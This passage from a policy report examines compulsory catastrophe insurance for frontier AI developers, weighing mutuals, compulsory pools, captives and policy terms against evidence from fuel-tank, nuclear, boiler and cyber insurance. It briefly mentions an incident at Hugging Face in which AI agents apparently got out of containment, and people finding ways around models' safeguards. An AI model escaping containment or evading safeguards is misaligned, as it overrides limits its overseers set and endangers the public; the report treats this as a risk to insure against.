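The technology also changes faster than insurers usually work. They normally enter a new market with small policies and expand as claims come in. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, but the length of the tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. New assessments would cover changes the developer announces. Quarterly tests are more useful when the model stays the same but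 someone finds a new way around its safeguards.

Trout accepts that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry, but points out that a government agency would lack it too. He suggests that a mutual owned by the developers could borrow their engineers, as the nuclear industry does. Weil expects insurers to hire the specialists who would otherwise work for private certifiers, or pay independent firms to do the assessments. Borrowed engineers would know the most, but they might hesitate to fail a company they would soon rejoin, and developers might not want a rival's staff to examine their models. The government could supply some of the missing knowledge. Trout and colleagues propose that it share summary scores from classified tests of how much models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

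The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff use the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to price each AI company's risk. Trout replies that a crude price is still useful. If insurers based premiums on the size of a developer's operations and the industries it serves, a developer would pay more as it expanded. As in Shavell's model, this would discourage excess activity without rewarding care. Required insurance would then work much like a tax on the scale of frontier AI, combined with any precautions insurers demanded as a condition of coverage.

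### Official scenario surveys

The US Treasury already makes insurers estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. It has surveyed them every year since 2016 through its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar survey for AI catastrophes.

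The Treasury publishes a detailed attack scenario, and insurers estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. An outside firm collects the estimates and gives the Treasury anonymous totals. The survey has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers in the market, and at least 90 percent respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. When insurers modelled an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

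Carpenter and colleagues argue that the exercise is cheap, because the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year. It also reaches more companies than a private exercise. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in the 2023 scenario exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Repeating the survey annually gives insurers and officials practice in thinking about unfamiliar disasters. If Trout is right that insurers do worst with risks they haven't thought of, that practice could be valuable even when the estimates are poor.

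To set a premium, an insurer needs both the losses and the chances of each accident in the scenario table. The survey would help only with the losses, because the Treasury asks what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. It is hard to accept the claim by Carpenter and colleagues that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI, because a loss estimate can't show that a scenario is far-fetched. They also acknowledge that AI disasters could spread around the world and set off further disasters, which would make the losses much harder to estimate than those from an explosion at a known address.

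The estimates could still help the regulator set the required coverage, since it has to put a dollar figure on the same disasters. The Treasury could try this without a new program by using an AI-assisted terrorist attack as the scenario for one of its existing surveys, as Trout and colleagues suggest.

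## Have insurers made other dangerous industries safer?

Insurers have made some dangerous activities safer, but their record is uneven and hard to measure. Boilers, reactors and cars all became much safer while insurers inspected, rated and tested them. But engineers and governments were working on the same problems, and when a whole industry is insured, few uninsured companies remain for comparison.

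### Regulation or damage control?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments or courts. Insurers gather information about many customers, compete for their business, and, unlike officials who set poor standards, lose money when they misjudge a risk. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they point out that an official has to decide whether every factory must install a certain device, while an insurer can offer a discount equal to the cost of the claims the device should prevent and let each factory decide whether to install it.

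Ben-Shahar and Logue give several examples. American car insurers pay for crash tests and publish safety ratings that cover more than the government's. Home insurers have funded a laboratory that simulates hurricanes and fires to learn which kinds of house survive. Car insurers often take 20 percent off the premium for LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. LoJack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so an insurer that covers many of those cars also benefits. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers are not always the better regulators, because an insurer's profit can conflict with society's interests.

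The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that such efforts usually amount to regulation. Insurance tends to make customers less careful, and much of what insurers do only offsets this effect. Suppose an industry has 10 accidents a year without insurance. Coverage makes companies less careful, and accidents rise to 14. The insurers then send inspectors, and accidents fall to 11. The inspectors have prevented three accidents a year, but the industry still has one more than it had without insurance.

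Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety, as Trout reports. Once an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further and warn that insurers can gain from harmful behaviour, because more danger increases demand for insurance. Trout thinks compulsory insurance would ease a related worry, that customers may stop buying insurance altogether once their insurer has made them very safe.

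To pass the sceptics' demanding test, insurance has to reduce accidents below the level that liability alone would produce. Trout replies that uninsured companies often take too little care, which leaves insurers room to improve on that level. Whether insurers do so in practice is an empirical question.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The most careful study of this question is about underground fuel tanks, mostly at gas stations. Steel tanks corrode, and leaking fuel can reach drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak, partly because many stations were small businesses that could go bankrupt instead of paying for a cleanup. The rule was a small version of what Weil proposes for AI, with a fixed amount of required coverage for companies that might be unable to pay damages.

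Private coverage was scarce and expensive at first, so many states set up public funds. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or history of leaks, and fuel taxes paid for the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

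Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether private insurance reduced leaks. They compared Michigan from 1990 to 2003 with Illinois and Indiana, both of which kept their funds. Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004 one large insurer, Zurich, charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997 one of three insurers refused to cover a typical set of unprotected steel tanks from 1975.

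These prices were high enough to change an owner's decision. At Zurich's rates, the owner of a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, which Yin and colleagues estimated would cost about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would have paid the same cost without saving anything on premiums.

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
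|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. They fell most in Michigan, by 1.53 more leaks a year per 100 facilities than in Illinois. Michigan had about 26,000 facilities, so Yin and colleagues concluded that the change prevented roughly 400 leaks a year. Over eight years, that saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

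That estimate assumes that without the change, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's did. But Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so its rate had more room to fall. If it had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities. On that assumption, the change prevented about 2,000 leaks over the eight years instead of about 3,200, and Michigan still had about a quarter fewer leaks than it would have had without the change.

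About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. At those stations, the number of tanks more than 20 years old held steady in Michigan and rose by 31 percent in Illinois. The other half came from closures. Michigan lost no larger a share of its stations than its neighbours did, but the stations it lost had leaked more often. Private insurance therefore seems to have led some owners to take more care and some of the most dangerous operators to stop, which are the two effects Weil expects it to have in AI.

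The state funds also had safety requirements but rarely enforced them. An EPA official told the researchers that administrators found it hard to refuse payment because owners and legislators regarded a cleanup as an entitlement. Refusing would also have left the leaked fuel in the ground. A private insurer could refuse to cover a bad tank before it leaked. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) concludes that insurance can lead to the right amount of care where fines and safety mandates do not, because small companies escape fines through bankruptcy and companies ignore the mandates.

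The Michigan study compares risk-based premiums only with flat-fee public funds, which Trout expects to produce the worst moral hazard of any arrangement. None of the three states left its tank owners uninsured, so the study can't show whether private insurance did better than liability alone. It therefore doesn't answer Abraham and Schwarcz's objection.

Private insurance also gave owners a new reason to hide leaks, since Zurich raised its premiums by 10 to 20 percent after one. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because an owner who hid a leak risked fines of $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a site before buying it. The researchers still wanted others to repeat the analysis in the nine other states that had since closed their funds.

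### Boilers, reactors and workplaces

Boiler insurance began after a series of deadly explosions. In the mid-19th century, there were more than 100 fatal boiler explosions a year, according to Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power. In April 1865, three of the four boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, killing at least 1,600 people. The next year, civic leaders in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which insured boilers that passed its inspection.

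A boiler that Hartford insured was probably safer than average, but partly because Hartford turned the dangerous ones away. Under voluntary insurance, the owner of a rejected boiler could keep using it. If the law had required coverage, a failed inspection would have shut the boiler down, so rejecting dangerous boilers would by itself have made the public safer. Better materials and public safety codes also reduced explosions over time, so we can't tell from the history how much of the improvement Hartford caused.

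Nuclear insurance provides better evidence that insurers can tell safe plants from unsafe ones. After Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to cover harm to the public. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants it insures, and the pool uses their findings to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with two other assessments of plant safety: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and an index that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, usually keeps private.

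A surcharge can be accurate without making operators safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit. But government inspectors and the industry institute were pressing for the same improvements, and there were no uninsured plants for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to insurers. The pool has also avoided covering the largest losses. Adjusted for inflation, the most it will pay is not much higher than in 1957.

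In the 1910s, American states began making employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and employers bought insurance to cover the cost. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed greatly in those years, so the decline alone is weak evidence that insurance made work safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's own claims. The effect was clearest at larger companies, which employ most workers.

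Car insurance, the usual model for the AI scheme, has had mixed effects on safety. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard, meaning that drivers took less care because they were insured. He also cites a recent study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Those who signed up were already safer than other drivers, and they became 30 percent safer once the monitoring began.

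### Pollution insurance in China

Two studies of environmental liability insurance in China found little or no benefit. In Trout's summary, Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the insurance made companies less careful overall, while Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) found at best a weak improvement.

Trout attributes the contrast with Michigan to the size of the losses. He finds that insurance tends to fail against frequent, minor pollution and to succeed against catastrophes such as oil spills, because an insurer makes more effort when a single claim could hurt it. But fuel tanks don't fit this explanation well. Leaks were common, and each cost about $125,000 on average to clean up, which could ruin a small gas station but not its insurer.

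Another explanation is that tank insurers could judge much of the risk cheaply from a tank's age, material and equipment, then look up the price in a table. A factory's ordinary pollution depends more on how its managers run it from day to day, which an insurer can't easily see. If this is right, insuring catastrophes will not make an industry safer unless the insurer can also observe the precautions that matter.

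### The record of cyber insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, base their doubts about AI insurance on the record of cyber insurers. For years, these insurers relied on long annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. A company might report that it monitored its network for intruders, but the insurer had no good way to check whether anyone read the alerts. Insurers also lacked data on which defences prevented losses. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, they had little idea what led to serious breaches, so they repeatedly set the wrong prices, often drained their reserves and then had to change course. A company with excellent security could not count on a lower premium, so it gained less from improving its security.

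Insurers have sometimes made cybersecurity worse. After a breach, an insurer may provide the customer with lawyers. Trout acknowledges that some of these lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account of its mistakes could help someone sue it. This reduces the insurer's legal risk, but the customer doesn't learn how the attackers got in. Trout describes similar behaviour in insurance against discrimination claims, where insurers have mostly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits.

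Cyber insurers have since improved their methods. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the cloud companies that host many of those systems. They have also agreed on some precautions to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Others also recommended it, but insurers could refuse to cover companies that didn't use it. Insurers helped make it standard before they could price each customer's risk accurately.

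### How well have insurers priced catastrophes?

Trout based his conclusion that insurers price recognised risks far better than unrecognised ones on four kinds of catastrophe: cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He relied largely on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. A ratio above 90 percent suggests that insurers charged too little or had unusually bad luck.

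| Risk | Had insurers recognised it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Coverage has stayed profitable and available |
| Large cyberattacks | Yes | The loss ratio was 32 percent in 2017, despite an attack that cost insurers $3 billion |
| Pandemic deaths (life insurance) | Yes | Insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well |
| Effects of lockdowns (business interruption and cyber insurance) | No | Insurers took unexpected losses |
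| Terrorism on the scale of September 11 | No | Insurers lost $32.5 billion, then raised prices sharply or withdrew |

Insurers overlooked lockdowns and terrorism in different ways. Many business interruption insurers thought their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled that the wording did not. American insurers hardly reacted to terrorist attacks before 2001, even when those attacks cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

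These cases concern pricing, and an insurer can profit without its customers becoming any less dangerous. Insurers can also protect their loss ratios with low policy limits and exclusions. Nuclear policies cover far less than the cost of a major accident, and most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. Insurers priced only the part of each risk that they kept.

The cyber case is also disputed. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised their premiums. Sceptics see this as a failure to price cyber risk. Trout attributes it to the pandemic, when attackers exploited the sudden move to working from home, and notes that loss ratios later returned to normal. His explanation is plausible, but it makes the worst years of cyber insurance an example of unrecognised risk rather than recognised risk. Under either explanation, behaviour changed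 and insurers' prices were wrong within about a year.

A further difficulty for AI is that insurers may respond to a danger by refusing to cover it. Before 2000, they worried that old software would fail when the date changed. They urged customers to fix their systems, but they also excluded the risk from their policies. This is another reason for the law to list the harms that a policy must cover.

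### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Insurers did best where they could see what made a customer dangerous. A tank's age predicts corrosion, and engineers can inspect a reactor. Cyber insurers did badly while they relied on what customers told them. An AI insurer would fall between these cases. It could test a developer's models directly and cheaply, which Trout considers an advantage over nuclear power, where nobody can run a reactor to the point of failure. But an insurer can learn less about the risk of a catastrophe from a test than about the risk of a leak from a tank's age. The three states also had about 236,000 tanks to learn from, while there are only a handful of frontier developers.

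The signs of danger also have to stay the same for long enough to be useful. Steel corrodes the same way every year, but hackers change their methods when a defence spreads, and AI developers change the product itself every few months. Frontier AI fails this condition more clearly than any other industry discussed here, so cyber insurers' continuous scanning is a better precedent for it than the nuclear pool's periodic inspections.

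The small number of developers does have an advantage. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, and a frontier developer's policy would easily qualify. One specialised insurer could also cover most of the industry. Even the sceptics agree that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance that found that monopoly insurers spend more on prevention.

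Price would probably influence AI developers less than it influenced station owners in Michigan. A station owner could save $3,300 by spending $2,700, and both sums mattered to a small business. A leading AI developer could pay a year's premium for the $300 million policy described earlier out of a few hours' revenue. Insurers would have to rely more on refusing coverage, as they did with the oldest tanks and with companies that lacked multi-factor authentication. A refusal is a serious threat only if the developer can't operate without insurance.

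The law also has to make harm expensive for the insurer. Workers' compensation did this by making employers pay regardless of fault. Victims of cyberattacks had to prove negligence, so cyber insurers could sometimes save more by suppressing evidence than by preventing attacks. Most claims against AI developers would now depend on negligence too, so AI insurers would have the same incentive. Strict liability would remove much of that incentive. Disclosure rules would also help. Trout credits breach-reporting laws with turning cyber insurers' attention back to preventing harm. California has taken a step in this direction. Schwarcz and Wolff note that its S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards.

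Even with strict liability, insurers have struggled with harm that appears long after its cause. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. By then some of the companies no longer existed, and higher premiums could not prevent exposure that had already happened. A developer that publishes a model's weights creates a similar problem if criminals are still using copies years later. Most other AI accidents would probably be discovered much sooner.

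In the two best-documented successes, insurers worked alongside a public regulator. Michigan's officials inspected 30 to 40 percent of the state's tanks each year, and federal rules set technical standards and penalties for owners who hid leaks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects every reactor that the insurers' engineers visit. Under Weil's proposal to replace official approval, AI insurers would have to do more of the oversight themselves than tank or reactor insurers have done.

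## Who may provide the coverage, and on what terms?

If a law required only that developers carry insurance, a developer could buy its policy from its own subsidiary, or choose one that excludes every disaster the legislature wanted covered. Trout compares two mandates. He thinks the first would achieve almost nothing and recommends the second.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
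| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent product failures | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for infrastructure failures, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for widespread failures of AI agents |
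| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No required rating | A or better from AM Best, which rates insurers |

### What would each mandate lead to?

Trout expects several excess and surplus insurers, which specialise in risks that standard insurers avoid, to compete for business under the broad mandate. The novelty of the risk would push prices up, but the chance to gain customers and claims data by selling early would push them down. Because each policy would expose them to only a small loss, insurers would do some modelling and then wait to see from claims whether they had charged enough.

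Insurers would also have little reason to worry about catastrophes. They would exclude such harms if the law let them, and if it didn't, a disaster could still cost them only $100 million per policy. An industry insider told Trout that an insurer might at best form a working group on these risks, and at worst assign them to someone who was already busy. The largest developers would use captives instead of outside insurers.

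Trout concludes that the broad mandate would do little for safety. It would still help some victims, because a small company that injured someone would have insurance to pay the damages. But that is an argument for ordinary business insurance and has little to do with licensing frontier AI.

Under the narrow mandate, he expects the opposite problem, a shortage of sellers. He thinks the market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million, the amount he thinks insurers would currently risk on an AI catastrophe. His $20 billion estimate is roughly what they have the capital to cover for one company.

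Anthropic's stock market filing warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company's insurance also did not pay all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such a catastrophe.

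If a $2 billion mandate took effect and no insurer would sell the coverage, every frontier developer would have to stop. Trout calls that "a pyrrhic victory". Weil accepts that a developer may have to wait until it can persuade an insurer to cover it, but his argument assumes that insurers would cover a safer developer. If they refuse the whole industry, no one can tell from the refusal which developers are dangerous, and no developer can get a policy by becoming safer.

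Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers join a compulsory pool if the developers don't. Whichever is formed would probably be the only seller of the coverage.

### Captives and self-insurance

The possible providers differ mainly in whose money pays for an accident, because that determines who has a reason to examine the developer.

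| Provider | Who bears the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurers | The insurers' investors | They may not sell enough coverage |
| Captive | The developer's own group | No outsider examines the developer |
| Self-insurance from capital | The developer and its investors | Investors also profit from speed |
| Mutual | All the member developers | Rivals gain power over one another |
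| Compulsory pool | The insurance industry | Its members never wanted the risk |

A captive insurer, which the developer owns, barely changes a rich developer's financial incentives. Suppose the developer pays its captive a premium of $150 million. If there is no accident, the money stays in the corporate group, so the premium is no real cost. If there is an accident, the group loses as much as it would have without a policy. A well-funded captive can therefore compensate victims without making the developer less careful, but it doesn't correct the developer's optimism or ease the race for market share.

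Companies have ordinary business reasons to use captives. A company with a captive avoids an outside insurer's markup, has to share less information, and can deal directly with reinsurers, which insure insurers. Google and Microsoft already have captives. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes the rapid spread of captives as a way to cover physical risks at data centres.

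A simple ban on captives would be easy to evade. A licensed insurer could sign the policy and then pass the whole risk back to the developer's captive through reinsurance, a practice known as fronting. To prevent this, the regulator would have to check who finally bears the loss. With that check in place, it could instead let a captive qualify if unrelated reinsurers carry, for example, half of the risk, since those reinsurers would then have a reason to inspect the developer.

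The richest developers could easily self-insure from capital. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's cash in October was more than 60 times the $2 billion that Trout's mandate would require. The developer would need to put the money in a separate fund for victims, out of reach of its other creditors. Weil's 2024 version relied on investors to examine the risk before they put up the capital. But shareholders gain if the developer beats its competitors, which gives them a reason to tolerate danger that an insurer, which earns only its premium, does not have.

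### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another. It argues that courts are too slow and too poorly equipped to manage AI risk, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong. A mutual insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. After an event like the Hugging Face breach, engineers from other laboratories might examine how the agents got out, and their employers would have money at stake in preventing a repeat.

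Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for the AI insurance start-up AIUC, which could gain business if developers formed a mutual. They disclose that Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC and that Kvist is a former product lead at Anthropic, a likely member of such a mutual. Trout also favoured a mutual in earlier research, which he says he completed before joining AIUC.

The case for a mutual is that its members know one another's business and share the cost of claims. According to Trout, the best-known examples of insurers improving safety nearly all involve mutuals. Members can put pressure on a careless member, and they can tell more easily than an outsider when one is hiding something. A mutual also returns any surplus to its members, which should make it cheaper than a commercial insurer.

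Suppose five developers each contribute $400 million to a mutual insurer, so it can pay one $2 billion claim. If one of them causes a $2 billion accident, it loses its own $400 million and the other four lose $1.6 billion between them. Each member therefore has a reason to watch the others, since it could lose $400 million from another member's accident. But a rich developer without insurance would have to pay the entire $2 billion itself, so joining the mutual gives it less reason to be careful unless the mutual charges riskier members more or makes them pay part of each claim.

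For a company with Anthropic's resources, $400 million is about 0.3 percent of its cash. The members might worry more about having to stop work, because the accident would empty the mutual and, under a strict mandate, all five developers would have to stop until they had refilled it. That prospect is a much stronger reason to supervise a rival, although it would also put the government under pressure to suspend the rule.

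Trout usually cites nuclear power as a precedent, but it only partly supports this proposal. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurers, covers harm to the public. Some evidence suggests that sharing liability makes operators watch each other. Reddy writes that each operator had to contribute if another had a major accident, and that the industry's self-regulatory institute emerged partly for this reason. However, operators founded the institute in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, when they also feared for the industry's future.

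Shipping offers a closer parallel. Shipowners formed the first protection and indemnity club in 1855, after a new British law exposed them to liabilities that marine insurers didn't want to cover. Twelve main clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026). They share any claim above $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance that extends coverage to $3.1 billion for a single claim. A club can charge shipowners more, or refuse to cover them, if they neglect its safety rules.

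Afroze would copy this design for businesses that sell or use AI agents in finance, healthcare and hiring. Businesses would have to join above a certain scale, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Each industry's pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above that. A pool could suspend a member's coverage until the member fixed its problems.

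The shipowners' clubs show that a mutual can provide more than the $2 billion of coverage Trout wants for harm to outsiders. They can because they have many members, and one collision doesn't make other ships more likely to sink. A frontier mutual would have perhaps five members using similar methods. If a disaster revealed a flaw they shared, or destroyed investors' confidence in AI, all of them could be short of money just when the mutual asked for more. The mutual would therefore need to arrange cash or reinsurance in advance, and reinsurers might be as reluctant as ordinary insurers to provide coverage.

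### A pool that insurers must join

Trout's fallback is a joint underwriting association, through which a government can make insurers share a risk none of them wants. If insurers split the risk according to their shares of the commercial liability market, one with 3 percent of the market would receive 3 percent of the AI premiums and pay $60 million of a $2 billion claim. No insurer would face ruin, and the association could employ specialists to inspect the developers, as the nuclear pool does.

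Trout expects this to cost developers substantially more than a mutual and to produce less investment in safety. That expectation depends on who sets the price. If officials held premiums down to keep AI companies competitive, insurers would have to cover the shortfall. They would probably try to pass it on to other customers, such as bakeries and building firms, which would then be subsidising frontier AI.

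Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a compulsory pool may turn a developer away. Governments usually create such pools so that everyone can get coverage. But refusal is likely to influence a rich developer more than a high premium would, so a pool that had to accept every applicant would lose its best means of making AI safer. The law could let the pool refuse any developer that did not meet published conditions, such as independent containment tests.

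If only one mutual or pool sold the coverage, a developer it refused could not try another insurer. Weil's scheme would also lose the comparison of several insurers' risk estimates. Trout accepts that loss because he expects a monopoly to invest more in safety.

He also warns that under negligence law, an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping the industry's usual practice undemanding, since courts look to that practice. It might even oppose a member that wanted to raise the standard. In a mutual, the developers would also save the cost of stricter precautions. Strict liability would remove this incentive, so it is more important if there is only one insurer.

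### Which policy terms matter?

Even a trustworthy provider can sell a policy that rarely pays. Listing the harms a policy must cover is not enough, because an insurer could offer a $2 billion policy with a separate $10 million limit for biological attacks. Trout's mandate would need to rule out such low limits as well as outright exclusions.

General exclusions can matter just as much. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which several governments blamed on Russia, insurers used war exclusions to contest a claim of about $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck. Merck and the insurers did not settle until 2024. If a hostile government used an AI model to attack a power grid, the developer's insurer could raise the same defence unless the law forbade it.

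A deductible can leave victims without full compensation if the developer can't pay it. Suppose a developer with $300 million causes $1 billion of damage, and its policy pays only for losses above $500 million. Victims receive $500 million from the insurer and at most $300 million from the developer. If the insurer had to pay the full $1 billion and then collect the deductible from the developer, the insurer would bear the $200 million shortfall. So before selling the policy, it would check that the developer could pay the deductible.

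When a developer is rich, a larger deductible gives it more reason to be careful but gives the insurer less reason to prevent accidents. Weil's idea that the policy should pay only after the developer's own assets run out would preserve the developer's full incentive. But if the developer had $200 billion, a $5 billion accident would cost the insurer nothing, so the insurer would have no reason to prevent one. A deductible of a few hundred million dollars would give the insurer more reason to act, though it would also shift more of the loss away from the developer.

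Policies also differ in how they treat claims that arrive late. An occurrence policy covers incidents that happen during the policy year, whenever the victims sue. A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force, or during an agreed extension. Insurers prefer claims-made policies for slow-developing harms because they offer more certainty. But if a developer went bankrupt and stopped paying premiums, victims who filed claims later would have no coverage. A mandate that allowed claims-made policies would need to require a long extension, paid for in advance.

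Cancellation is harder for AI than for cars. An insurer that discovers a serious flaw will want to cancel at once, but the model may be running in hospitals and banks. The law could require the insurer to notify the regulator and keep the policy in force, perhaps for 60 days, while the developer shuts the model down safely. Victims should still be able to claim if the developer has broken the policy's conditions, as the rocket launch rules already provide.

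The insurer must also be able to pay claims after a disaster. Trout's rating requirement is partly meant to stop a weak insurer from winning business by charging too little. A captive insurer has less reason to protect its rating, because it sells only to its owner. American states run guaranty funds that pay some claims when an insurer fails, but these generally exclude excess and surplus insurers, the most likely sellers of AI coverage. A regulator should also ask how much an insurer has invested in AI companies, since those shares could collapse just when the insurer needs money to pay claims.

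### Who would find the requirement hardest to meet?

A $2 billion policy priced at 6 to 10 percent of its limit would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and the rate might well be higher for a limit that large. Anthropic earns about that much in a day, but a start-up with yearly revenue of $50 million couldn't pay it.

Trout's narrow mandate would exempt most small companies, and he suggests that those it did cover could carry less insurance if they did less business. A developer with a tenth of the activity might need $200 million of coverage, costing $12 million to $20 million a year. This would keep the market open, but some dangers don't shrink with the number of customers, since a single user could start a pandemic. Small developers are also the most likely to be judgment-proof, so an exemption based on what a model can do would be safer than one based on the company's size.

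The rule on captives also affects competition. If captives were allowed, the largest developers would insure themselves cheaply while smaller rivals paid market prices or found no seller. Barring captives would put them on more equal terms, provided a mutual or pool existed. Without one, smaller developers would still struggle to find coverage. Insurance can also help small companies compete. Trout and colleagues report that after Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect customers from copyright claims over its AI tools, smaller vendors bought insurance to make similarly credible promises.

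Open-weight developers would have the most trouble. They may earn nothing from people who run their models, so they can't pass on a premium that rises with use. Their insurer also can't monitor that use. They would probably have to pay for many years of coverage before release. A company might afford this for a model that tests showed to be fairly harmless, but few universities or non-profits could afford it for a very capable one. The requirement would come close to banning publication of the most capable models' weights, though insurers rather than officials would make the decision.

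If a foreign developer had to buy liability insurance before selling access to its model, the insurer would have to inspect laboratories abroad. The developer's government might not allow this, and an insurer that couldn't inspect them would charge more or refuse coverage. Model weights that anyone can download for free from a foreign website are much harder to control. A government could require coverage from the cloud companies that host them, but not from everyone who downloads a copy. A strict mandate might therefore lead some users to switch from an insured domestic model to an uninsured foreign one.

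A mutual raises the most serious competition problem, because established developers would help decide whether a new rival could operate. They could set high entry fees or adopt standards that suited their own methods. Trout argues that the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer, because no single member would control the board and the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, doesn't protect boycotts. But three large members could outvote a newcomer even if none of them controlled the board alone, and the newcomer could run out of money before a lawsuit over an unfair exclusion was resolved.

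Trout thinks the Act largely allows a mutual, while Afroze proposes that legislators grant the pools a qualified immunity from antitrust law. Courts have read the Act's protection narrowly, so it might cover shared premiums but not an agreement to delay a new kind of model. In either case, independent directors and a right of appeal to an outside body would make it harder to abuse the power to exclude developers. The mutual could also follow the shipping clubs, where members set policy and professional managers assess the risks, so that developers wouldn't have to show their models to competitors.

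Some developers are already cooperating on standards, without insuring each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body would raise many of the same worries about competition. Unless its members also agreed to pay for one another's accidents, it would lack the financial stake that Weil considers essential for trustworthy private standards.

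## Who pays for harm larger than any policy?

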